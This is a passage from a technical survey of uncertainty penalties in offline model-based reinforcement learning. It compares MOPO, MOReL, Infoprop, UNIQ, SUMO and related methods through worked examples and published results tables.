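The guarantee holds only if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and Yu and colleagues had no estimate with this property. They instead set u to the largest noise standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune λ rather than calculating it from the bound.

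In the earlier ensemble example, three networks predict means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, each with a noise variance of 0.1. The standard deviation is √0.1, so at λ = 1 MOPO deducts about 0.32 from the reward. It would deduct the same amount if all three networks predicted 1.4, because the formula does not use the means. If the networks agreed on 1.4 but each predicted a noise variance of 0.4, the deduction would double to about 0.63. MOPO therefore penalises an agent on a well-studied slippery ramp for slips that its expected return already includes.

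The original MOPO formula measures uncertainty by predicted noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says MOPO-style methods typically use ensemble disagreement, which may be true of later variants. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covered both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Predicted noise might do this if it rose in unfamiliar places, but nothing in the training makes it rise there. Chua and colleagues had already warned that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs.

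Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with no penalty and with two other penalties. One was based on how far any network's mean lies from the ensemble average, and the other on the model's true error, which they could measure in the simulator on two of the tasks. They used two D4RL datasets and two tasks in which the agent has to do something new. In one, the data come from a HalfCheetah learning to run, and the agent has to make it jump. In the other, the data come from a four-legged robot, Ant, learning to run straight ahead, and the agent has to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

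| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not measured | 3,819 | not measured |

Yu and colleagues conclude that both penalties do significantly better than no penalty. The table supports this for the new tasks but not for HalfCheetah medium-replay, where the penalty made no difference. On the jumping task, the results without a penalty varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on that task, so the true benefit there may be smaller than it appears.

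The noise-based penalty did at least as well as the disagreement penalty on the new tasks, even though disagreement is the better-motivated estimate. On the jumping task, it also scored slightly higher than a penalty based on the true error. These returns alone cannot show how closely either penalty tracks the model's errors.

On the jumping task, MOPO's return was more than twice the 1,809 of the best run in the data. That would be hard to match with a method that keeps the policy close to its data. But MOPO could generalise only so far. When Yu and colleagues changed the Ant task to running at 60 degrees, MOPO's average return was 841, less than half that of the best run in the data, and at 90 degrees it was −503.

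MOPO also did worse than MBPO on one of the twelve D4RL datasets, Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 against MBPO's 56.0. Simply imitating the actions in the data scored 111.9. For most of these datasets, Yu and colleagues tried rollouts of one and five steps with λ at 1 and 5, and reported the combination with the best final performance, which a real offline learner could not use to choose its settings.

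### MOReL's dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a different form of pessimism. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. In the ideal version, a pair is known if the agent can guarantee that δ, the model's error there, is at most a small threshold α. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, the model sends it to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step.

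This also limits how far the model can overestimate a policy. If rewards lie between −R and R and the agent knows the distribution of its starting states, the overestimate is at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)². For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the limit is 1.8, while the highest possible return is 10. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the limit to 198. Returns then range from −100 to 100, so no overestimate could exceed 200, and the guarantee is almost useless.

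Pessimism lowers performance when the best policy has to pass through the unknown region, and the loss is larger the sooner the policy gets there. In Kidambi and colleagues' bound, the term for this loss is 2R/(1 − γ) times γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the region. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 11.8 if T is 5, but only 0.1 if T is 50. They also prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better, because the data do not contain the necessary information.

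Nobody can guarantee a neural network's accuracy in this way, so the practical version of MOReL uses disagreement between networks instead. It trains four networks and takes the largest distance between any two of their predicted means. In the three-network example, the distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the disagreement is 1.0. If the networks all predicted a mean of 1.4, the disagreement would be zero, however much noise they predicted.

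The agent compares this number with a threshold equal to the mean disagreement in the dataset plus β times the standard deviation of those disagreements. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, then β = 5 gives a threshold of 0.7, and the prediction in the example ends the rollout.

Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Suppose a shortcut takes the warehouse robot through two unfamiliar positions to a reward of 10. With u = 0.5 at each position and λ = 1, the total penalty is about 1, so the shortcut is still worth taking. Under MOReL, the rollout ends at the first unfamiliar position. But a large enough model error can outweigh a gradual penalty. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 beyond those positions, a penalty of 1 will not deter the agent, whereas ending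 the rollout prevents it from receiving the imaginary reward.

Kidambi and colleagues tested the choice of threshold on Hopper, setting it to different multiples of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the pessimistic model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
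| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With strict thresholds, the model underestimated the return and the policy was poor. Kidambi and colleagues explain that rollouts that end abruptly make the policy harder to optimise. With no threshold, the policy had the highest return in the model, but its true return was about 850 lower, a sign of model exploitation. The best true return came from allowing as much disagreement as the data contained. That threshold is a sensible starting point for a designer, though the evidence comes from one task.

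In these Hopper runs, the reward in HALT was zero. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the negative reward mattered little on their tasks, where the agent earns positive rewards for making progress and misses later ones if the rollout ends early. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in a dead end with a reward of zero. A zero reward would be risky in a task where most rewards are negative. A robot that gets a reward of −1 per step for the energy it uses, and is far from any positive reward, could do better in the model by heading straight for states where the model is unsure, because the negative rewards stop there.

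On the twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, and MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets. These results do not settle which kind of pessimism is better, because the two methods also train the policy with different algorithms. Kidambi and colleagues also used runs in the real environment to help choose settings.

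### Ending rollouts without a penalty

A third option is to stop using the model where its predictions are uncertain, without penalising the agent for going there. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues define the certain area as all state-action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold κ₁. A rollout ends when it leaves this area. The idea comes from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, whose method, MACURA, adapts the length of MBPO's rollouts to the model's uncertainty.

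Cutting off a rollout this way keeps bad simulated data out of training but, unlike MOReL's HALT state, does not change the reward, so it does not make the agent pessimistic. The critic still estimates the value of the last state, and may estimate that going further would bring more reward. This suits an online agent, because visiting the uncertain area in reality lets the model learn about it. An offline agent cannot collect new data, so its critic would have to extrapolate beyond the area where the model is certain.

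Small errors can add up even when the uncertainty of each step is limited. If every prediction of the robot's position is off by a centimetre in the same direction, the simulated robot is a metre away from the real one after 100 steps. PETS and MBPO also switch between networks when they draw simulated states, and where the networks disagree, this adds randomness that the real world does not have. In the three-network example, the simulated next states have a variance of 0.287, of which only 0.1 is predicted noise.

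### Separating noise from ignorance with Infoprop

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called Infoprop. Infoprop treats the networks' predictions as imperfect measurements of the same real distribution. It combines them into a best estimate of that distribution, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. In the example, the networks all predict the same amount of noise, so the estimate has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.1. The variance of the networks' means, 0.187, measures how unreliable these predictions are.

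Infoprop then draws a sample from the ensemble as before, but treats it as a corrupted message about the real next state. It corrects the message using the fraction

K = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement)

which in the example is 0.1 / 0.287, or about 0.35. Suppose the sample is 2.0, which is 0.6 above the mean. Infoprop keeps 35% of this difference, so its estimate of the real next state is 1.4 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.61, with a remaining variance of (1 − 0.35) × 0.1 = 0.065. It draws the simulated state from this distribution. Over many samples, the simulated states have a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.1, so the extra randomness has gone.

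The remaining variance also measures how much information the model has lost. If the networks agree perfectly, K is 1 and the remaining variance is zero, so the sample fully determines the simulated state. The more they disagree, the less can be inferred from the sample about which state would have followed in reality. Infoprop converts the remaining variance into an entropy, in bits, and adds up the entropies along the rollout. It ends the rollout if the entropy of a single step exceeds one limit, κ₁, or the total exceeds another, κ₂.

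To set these limits, Frauenknecht and colleagues measure the information loss on every recorded transition, separately for each variable in the state. They set κ₁ to the 99th percentile of these losses and κ₂ to 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 0.02 bits, κ₂ is 2 bits, so a rollout that loses 0.02 bits per step can last about 100 steps, while one that loses 0.1 bits per step has to end after about 20. They used the same percentiles in all their simulated tasks. This partly avoids the tuning that made MOPO's λ a problem, because the limits adjust to the data.

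A weakness of the formula is that the remaining variance can never exceed the predicted noise variance. If the disagreement in the example were a hundred times larger, the remaining variance would rise only from 0.065 to just under 0.1. Where the networks predict very little noise, the information loss will therefore look small even if they strongly disagree. Predicted noise is also unreliable far from the data. The 2026 overview allows other measures for κ₁, including direct comparisons between pairs of networks, which could catch such cases.

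The method also relies on Frauenknecht and colleagues' assumptions that the ensemble has sufficient capacity and that, within the certain area, its networks do not underestimate the real noise and the average of their predictions is unbiased. An error that all the networks share adds almost nothing to the information loss, so the rollout continues. The 2025 paper supports the last two assumptions with a simple simulated example, in which Infoprop's rollouts were slightly noisier than reality but showed no substantial bias, and reports similar behaviour on larger tasks.

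In simulation, Infoprop made much longer rollouts usable. On Hopper, after 120,000 steps of real experience, MBPO's rollouts spread too widely within 11 steps, while Infoprop's stayed consistent for up to 100. On several tasks, agents trained on Infoprop's rollouts learned as well as MACURA or better, and clearly better than MBPO. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated body, learning was unstable despite the more accurate simulated data. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits or loses its ability to learn.

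### Learning on a real robot

The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its controller keeps it balanced. It has no direct way to steer, and *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) notes that classic linear control methods cannot turn it. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop to teach it to race around a fixed track. They simulated the robot's motion with an ensemble trained on real data rather than a hand-built physics simulator. A computing cluster ran large numbers of rollouts inside the ensemble to train the policy, which they then ran on the robot to collect more data.

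The first minute of data came from a person steering the robot with a joystick through an existing controller, an approximate form of model predictive control. The agent completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11, when it averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller. The agent took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, which is hard to reproduce in a simulator based only on physics.

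This shows that an agent can learn a difficult task on real hardware from very little data, using a model that estimates its own uncertainty. The evidence that the uncertainty estimates were responsible for this success is weaker, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and do not compare it with the same system without Infoprop's limits. The comparison with the older controller is also uneven, because nobody had designed a controller for this race before.

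### Avoiding failures during training

An online agent can also treat uncertainty as a danger to avoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe two methods from their group that do this while the agent is still learning. In one of these, Dyna-SAuR, one policy tries to earn reward and a second acts as a safety filter. The filter checks each proposed action and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that should keep the robot safe. It learns what is safe from long Infoprop rollouts, in which leaving the region where the model is certain counts as a failure, just as a crash does.

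The filter resembles MOReL in this respect, but it permits more over time, because the certain area grows as the agent collects data near its edge. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR reduces failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures within a budget. It offers no strict guarantee, because the filter is a network trained on a limited number of simulated runs.

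The second method, UPSi, plans ahead before each action instead of using a trained filter. It looks for a plan that would let the robot continue safely after the action, and changes the action if it finds none. The plan must stay where the model is certain, and UPSi calculates the full set of states that the robot might reach under the ensemble's predictions. This calculation is rigorous given the ensemble, but it assumes that the ensemble correctly identifies where its predictions are accurate. In training, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simplified version, which they say substantially reduced failures.

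## How closely the penalties follow the model's real errors

An uncertainty penalty has to be larger where the model's predictions are worse, but nobody can check this for a real robot in states the data do not cover. In a simulator, researchers can place the robot in any state, run the true dynamics for one step and compare the result with the model's prediction. Lu, Ball and colleagues used simulators this way in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to compare six penalties, all computed from the same ensembles.

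### Six penalties from one ensemble

Two of the penalties are MOPO's, which is the largest amount of noise that any network predicts, and MOReL's, which is the largest distance between any two networks' means. Another two are the ensemble variance, which is the total variance from the standard deep ensemble recipe, and its square root, the ensemble standard deviation. These last two combine the networks' disagreement with their average predicted noise, so they do not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

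The other two compare whole distributions. Log-likelihood variance comes from LOMPO, a 2020 method for learning from images. It draws a next state from one network, takes the logarithm of the probability density each network gives to that state, and computes the variance of these logarithms. Leave-one-out divergence comes from M2AC, a 2020 online method. It picks one network at random, merges the others into a single normal distribution, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the picked network's distribution and the merged one, which measures how much they differ.

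In the earlier example, three networks predict means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, each with a noise variance of 0.1. These predictions give the six penalties below.

| Penalty | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.32 |
| Largest distance between means (MOReL) | 1.0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.54 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.287 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 4.3 if the sampled state is 2.0, or 0.44 if it is 1.4 |
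| Leave-one-out divergence | 3.7 if it picks the third network, or 0.40 if it picks the second |

The last two penalties vary about tenfold with the random draw, even though the ensemble's predictions stay the same. Log-likelihoods are also very sensitive to the predicted noise, because their formula divides by it. If each network predicted a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the log-likelihood variance at 2.0 would rise a hundredfold, but the ensemble standard deviation would fall slightly, to 0.44.

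### Testing the penalties on an exploited model

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper, using the D4RL datasets. In the first, Transfer, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and evaluated it on the others for the same robot, which came from different policies. For example, a model trained on the medium data predicted transitions from the random data.

The second test, True Model-Based, uses the kind of data that a policy produces when it exploits the model. The researchers trained policies in the model without a penalty and compared each policy's return there with its return in the real simulator. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overstated most, ran them in the model and recorded every penalty at each step. They then loaded each state and action from these runs into the real simulator and recorded the true next state.

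Both tests compared the penalties with the squared distance between the predicted and true next states, which is a reasonable measure of error because these simulators are deterministic. The table gives the rank correlations, which are 1 if a penalty puts the transitions in the same order as the errors and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, Transfer | HalfCheetah, True Model-Based | Hopper, Transfer | Hopper, True Model-Based |
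|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or joint best in every column, but its lead over the penalties of MOPO and MOReL was small. Leave-one-out divergence was almost useless on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues note that this divergence was designed for online learning with much less data, and LOMPO's penalty for a different kind of model with better-behaved dynamics.

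On HalfCheetah, the correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the model's error fell from 0.82 in the Transfer test to 0.61 on the exploited model. If the penalty and the error were jointly normal, the penalty would be higher for the worse of two random predictions about 81% of the time at a correlation of 0.82, and about 72% of the time at 0.61. The correlation did not fall on Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers need better penalties for the errors that arise in offline learning. Part of the fall on HalfCheetah may be statistical, since a correlation also tends to shrink when the errors in a sample vary less.

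*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that errors outside the data are typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. That fits the Transfer results better than it fits the exploited HalfCheetah model. Even the second test is easier than actual use in one respect, because its policies were trained without a penalty. Training against a penalty rewards a policy for finding errors that the penalty misses.

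The linear correlations were lower. On the exploited HalfCheetah model, the linear correlation with the error was 0.52 for the ensemble standard deviation and 0.42 for MOPO's penalty. A penalty can therefore rank the transitions by error fairly well and still be far from proportional to the error.

Lu and colleagues also compared the penalties with how improbable the true next state was under the model. In the HalfCheetah Transfer test, the ensemble standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with this improbability. That figure overstates how well the penalty follows the model's errors, because the model's predicted noise affects both quantities.

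### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Across 30,000 simulated trajectories, the typical error grew with the length of the rollout on almost every dataset. Within a single rollout, however, the error tended to come in spikes, and the simulated robot often returned to states where the model predicted well. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the penalties detected individual large errors. They labelled transitions with errors above the 90th percentile as events and measured how well each penalty separated these from the rest. They repeated the test for unfamiliar inputs, labelling each transition by the distance from its state-action pair to the nearest one in the data.

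The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over the Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets.

| Events above the | Area under the curve, large errors | Area under the curve, large distances | Average precision, large errors |
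|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 99th percentile | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The penalty was better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the difference had nearly disappeared at the 99th percentile. In one Hopper trajectory, the model predicted accurately at states far from its data but made a large error at a state close to it.

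A network can predict well far from its data if it has learned a regularity that still holds there. Suppose the warehouse robot's data contain speeds of up to one metre per second, and the network has learned that the next position is the current one plus the speed times the time step. It will probably predict well at 1.2 metres per second too. But close to a shelf, a difference of one centimetre in the robot's position can determine whether it drives past or hits the shelf, so the network can be badly wrong even when its data include nearby states.

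Low uncertainty far from the data can also be a failure. Lu and colleagues mention feature collapse, in which a network represents distant inputs much like familiar ones and so treats them alike, whether or not they behave alike. But where the predictions are accurate, an agent can learn from simulated experience that its dataset lacks. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the success of model-based methods. Methods that penalise every unfamiliar action lose this benefit.

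The penalties do less well on average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged transitions that are real events, averaged over different thresholds. At the 99th percentile it was 0.25, far better than the 0.01 expected from guessing, but most flagged transitions were still false positives. Ending the rollout at every flag would therefore discard a lot of usable experience. Because rollouts can recover from a spike, Lu and colleagues suggest penalising the individual transition and letting the rollout continue.

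### Ensemble size, penalty weight and rollout length

MOPO computes its penalty from seven networks and MOReL from four. A penalty that takes a maximum tends to grow as networks are added, even if the uncertainty stays the same. If the networks' means were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest distance between two of them would average 2.1 with four networks and 3.5 with 15, an increase of 69%. The standard deviation of the means would rise by only about 19%. A designer who adds networks to MOReL's penalty therefore has to readjust the threshold or weight. In the tests, the ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least with the number of networks.

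Adding networks did not always make a penalty more accurate. The best number of networks depended on the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and adding more sometimes improved the rank correlation while lowering the linear correlation.

Lu and colleagues then chose the penalty, the number of networks, the weight λ and the rollout length for each dataset using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. Otherwise they trained agents much as in MOPO. The table compares their results with those from their own rerun of MOPO.

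| Dataset | Chosen penalty | Networks | λ | Rollout steps | MOPO score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | Ensemble standard deviation | 10 | 6.64 | 12 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | Ensemble variance | 11 | 0.96 | 37 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | Ensemble variance | 12 | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | Largest predicted noise | 7 | 4.56 | 5 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
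| Hopper random | Ensemble standard deviation | 6 | 4.46 | 47 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | Largest predicted noise | 7 | 5.90 | 5 | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 7 | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | Largest predicted noise | 12 | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d random | Ensemble variance | 10 | 0.21 | 12 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | Ensemble standard deviation | 13 | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
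| Walker2d medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 8 | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | Ensemble standard deviation | 12 | 0.99 | 37 | 46.2 | 97.1 |
| Average | | | | | 34.2 | 65.2 |

The average nearly doubled, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets. MOPO's designers had tried only 1 and 5 for λ and for the rollout length. Lu and colleagues found best values from 0.21 to 39 for λ and from 5 to 47 steps for the rollout length. (They say they searched λ from 1 to 100, which is inconsistent with the three best values below 1.) They conclude that long rollouts work if the penalty is large enough. The results on Hopper medium and medium-expert fit this, but the best setting found on Walker2d medium-expert combined 37-step rollouts with a λ of about 1.

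The penalty formula seems to matter less than the other settings. On Hopper medium-expert, the tuned agent used the same penalty as MOPO but with more networks, a much larger penalty weight and far longer rollouts, and the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. Some of the gains may reflect variation between runs. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the tuned settings are close to a combination in MOPO's original search, and MOPO's score had a standard deviation of 23.6 across four runs.

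The search did not always choose the most accurate penalty either. It chose MOPO's predicted noise on three datasets, although the ensemble standard deviation had the higher rank correlation. The ensemble variance never did well on Hopper but was a good choice on two HalfCheetah datasets. Squaring a penalty barely changes the order of its values but makes large values much larger relative to small ones. If two standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, the second is four times the first, but the second variance is 16 times the first. Lu and colleagues think the relative sizes of a penalty's values may matter as much as its accuracy.

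They also found that the published code for MOPO and MOReL differs from the papers. MOReL's code, for example, has no HALT state and appears to use a fixed reward formula instead of the learned one the paper describes. These differences are another reason not to credit MOReL's higher scores to its kind of pessimism.

Later papers use different formulas. *VIPO* (2025) and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the largest predicted noise. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between two networks' predicted rewards, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the variance across networks. Ensemble sizes differ too. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models, while *Offline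 Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws its ensemble from a pool of 100.

### What tuning means for an offline method

The search had to score every candidate policy to choose settings for each dataset. Lu and colleagues look forward to methods that assess an agent "without querying the environment", which implies that their own search ran candidates in the real simulator. The 65.2 therefore shows what the method can achieve when someone already knows good settings, not what a user with only a dataset should expect.

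In a more realistic test from the same study, Lu and colleagues used the same penalty (ensemble standard deviation), rollout length (20 steps) and number of networks (10) for all twelve datasets. The algorithm adjusted λ during training to keep the average penalty near 1, so an average uncertainty of 0.2 would lead to a λ of about 5. This agent averaged 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO, which its designers had tuned for each dataset. Allowing a choice between two setups raised the average to 57.8, but choosing the better one again requires a score from the real environment. About half of the total improvement over MOPO therefore did not depend on tuning for each dataset.

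*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which applies offline learning to keeping buses evenly spaced by holding them at stops, calls tuning in the "real environment" common in this literature and argues for a safer method that uses only historical data. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who showed that each algorithm's performance changes with how many real evaluations its designers allow themselves, a number that papers often omit.

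Methods for choosing settings from the data alone are not yet dependable. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a score for ranking settings without the environment. The score had a statistically significant, strong positive correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On ten tasks that allowed a comparison with older methods, it met this standard on six, and the best older method met it on four. A user with a new dataset would not know whether the score works for their task.

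### Recalibrating a dynamics model

Tuning is needed partly because the size of an uncertainty estimate has no fixed relation to the size of the error. Recalibration is meant to correct this using data held back from training. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) applied it to dynamics models in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. For a continuous prediction, such as a position, the true value should fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time.

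Their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent collects data with its current model, and the algorithm splits all the data so far into a training set and a calibration set.
2. The model trains on the training set only.
3. For each transition in the calibration set, the algorithm computes the probability p that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred.
4. It fits an increasing curve R that converts each stated probability into the frequency found in the calibration set.
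5. The agent plans with the corrected probabilities, collects more data and starts again.

Suppose the model predicts the robot's position with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its 90% point is then 12.8 cm above the mean. If only 75% of the calibration outcomes fall below that point, R(0.9) = 0.75 and the model is overconfident. If 90% of the outcomes fall below the model's 98% point, R(0.98) = 0.9, and the correction widens the prediction by moving the 90% point to 20.5 cm above the mean.

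Malik and colleagues tested this on stock ordering for the 100 best-selling items in an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Their reward was minus the sum of wasted items and unmet demand. Recalibration raised the reward from −20,506 to −16,793 by reducing unmet demand, though waste increased. They also recalibrated a version of PETS on HalfCheetah, and it came close to its best performance with about half as much data as the previous leading method.

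A calibrated model can still be uninformative. Suppose pallets block the aisle only on Mondays, and it is clear on 80% of days. A model that predicts an 80% chance of a clear aisle every day is calibrated, but it misses the Monday pattern. Recalibration corrects the model's total uncertainty without separating out the epistemic part. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

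The larger problem for offline learning is that the new policy visits different states and actions from those used to calibrate the model. Malik and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, a model gives the correct average value of a policy if it is calibrated on the states and actions that the policy visits. An online agent can roughly meet this condition because it collects new data in every round, but an offline agent can calibrate only on data from the old policy.

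Suppose that recalibrated 90% intervals contain the true outcome 90% of the time on held-out data. That average could combine 92% on dry floor, which makes up 95% of the data, with 52% on wet floor, which makes up the rest. If a new policy spends 60% of its time on wet floor, its intervals will contain the true outcome only 0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 52% = 68% of the time. The designer could not detect this problem from the held-out average, and optimisation may favour policies that use the wet floor because the model predicts they will be fast there.

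### Conformal rescaling of value disagreement

Conformal prediction is another way to set the scale of an uncertainty estimate from held-out data. In its usual form, the designer trains a model, computes its errors on n held-out examples, and sorts them from smallest to largest. To cover 90% of new cases, the designer sets the threshold at the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 held-out examples, this is the 90th error. The error on a new example then has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, however poor the model is. The guarantee requires the new example and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source.

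Steps along a trajectory generally do not meet this condition, because each depends on the one before. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore adapts the method to cover whole trajectories. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a version that updates the threshold as new outcomes arrive. An offline agent cannot make these updates while it trains.

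Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies conformal rescaling to value estimates in offline learning. UNIQ builds on IQL, a method that learns values only from actions in the data. A setting called the expectile, τ, controls how much weight IQL gives to the better of these actions. With τ = 0.5, the value of a state is the average over the recorded actions, and a higher τ moves it towards the best ones. IQL uses one τ everywhere, while UNIQ lowers it where value networks disagree:

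1. UNIQ holds back 20% of the data and trains several value networks on the rest. Their disagreement about a state is σ.
2. For each held-back transition, it computes how far the value of the state is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The conformal threshold q covers 90% of these gaps.
3. It divides each disagreement by the threshold, giving u = σ/q.
4. It sets τ close to its upper limit, usually 0.9, where u is well below 1, and close to 0.5 where u is well above 1.
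5. In the Bellman update, it also subtracts κσ from the value of the next state, where κ plays the same role as λ.

For example, if q = 4, a disagreement of 2 gives u = 0.5 and τ = 0.87, while a disagreement of 6 gives u = 1.5 and τ = 0.53. Measuring all rewards in units ten times smaller would multiply both σ and q by ten and leave u unchanged, which makes the same settings for τ more likely to work across tasks.

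But q, like λ, is a single number for the whole task, so it cannot correct the relative sizes of the disagreements. Upadhyay says that it gives no guarantee for individual states. The conformal guarantee also applies to the gaps in step 2, not to the disagreement or the error in the value. Several networks can closely satisfy the Bellman update and still share a wrong value. Upadhyay also acknowledges that the guarantee holds for transitions like those held back, while the learned policy may visit others.

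On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs and IQL 81.6 in published results. EDAC, which uses a large ensemble of critics, scored 92.9. It is unclear how much the rescaling contributed, because Upadhyay's test of it also changed κ. Upadhyay reports that removing rescaling lowered the score on Hopper medium-replay from 59.3 to 16.1 in a single run, but κ was 0 with rescaling and 1 without it. With rescaling and κ = 1, the score was 13.7, so this comparison gives no evidence that rescaling helped. UNIQ still needs a κ for each task, which Upadhyay chose from held-out data.

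Conformal methods for robots commonly apply a single correction to all states and actions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) criticises this practice and uses camera images to adjust the correction to the surroundings. In the wet-floor example, a robot that could see the puddles might widen its intervals only near them.

### Searching for similar data

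Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, in *SUMO*, a method from 2025, do without disagreement. SUMO treats each simulated transition as a point made up of the state, the action and the predicted next state, and searches the dataset for the nearest recorded transition. The uncertainty is

u = log(1 + distance to the nearest recorded transition)

Suppose the data contain a transition in which the robot drives forward from 1.0 to 1.1 metres. If the model is given the same starting position and action but predicts a final position of 3.0 metres, the distance is 1.9 and u is log 2.9, or about 1.06. If the search used only the state and action, it would find an exact match and u would be 0.

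SUMO tracked the model's error much more closely when it included the next state. Qiao and colleagues trained a policy inside the model without a penalty, ran it for 100 steps from each of 100 starting states, and replayed the transitions in the real simulator, much as in the True Model-Based test. Across six datasets, SUMO's rank correlation with the error averaged 0.83 with the next state and 0.63 without it. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the distance of a state and action from the data is an imperfect guide to error.

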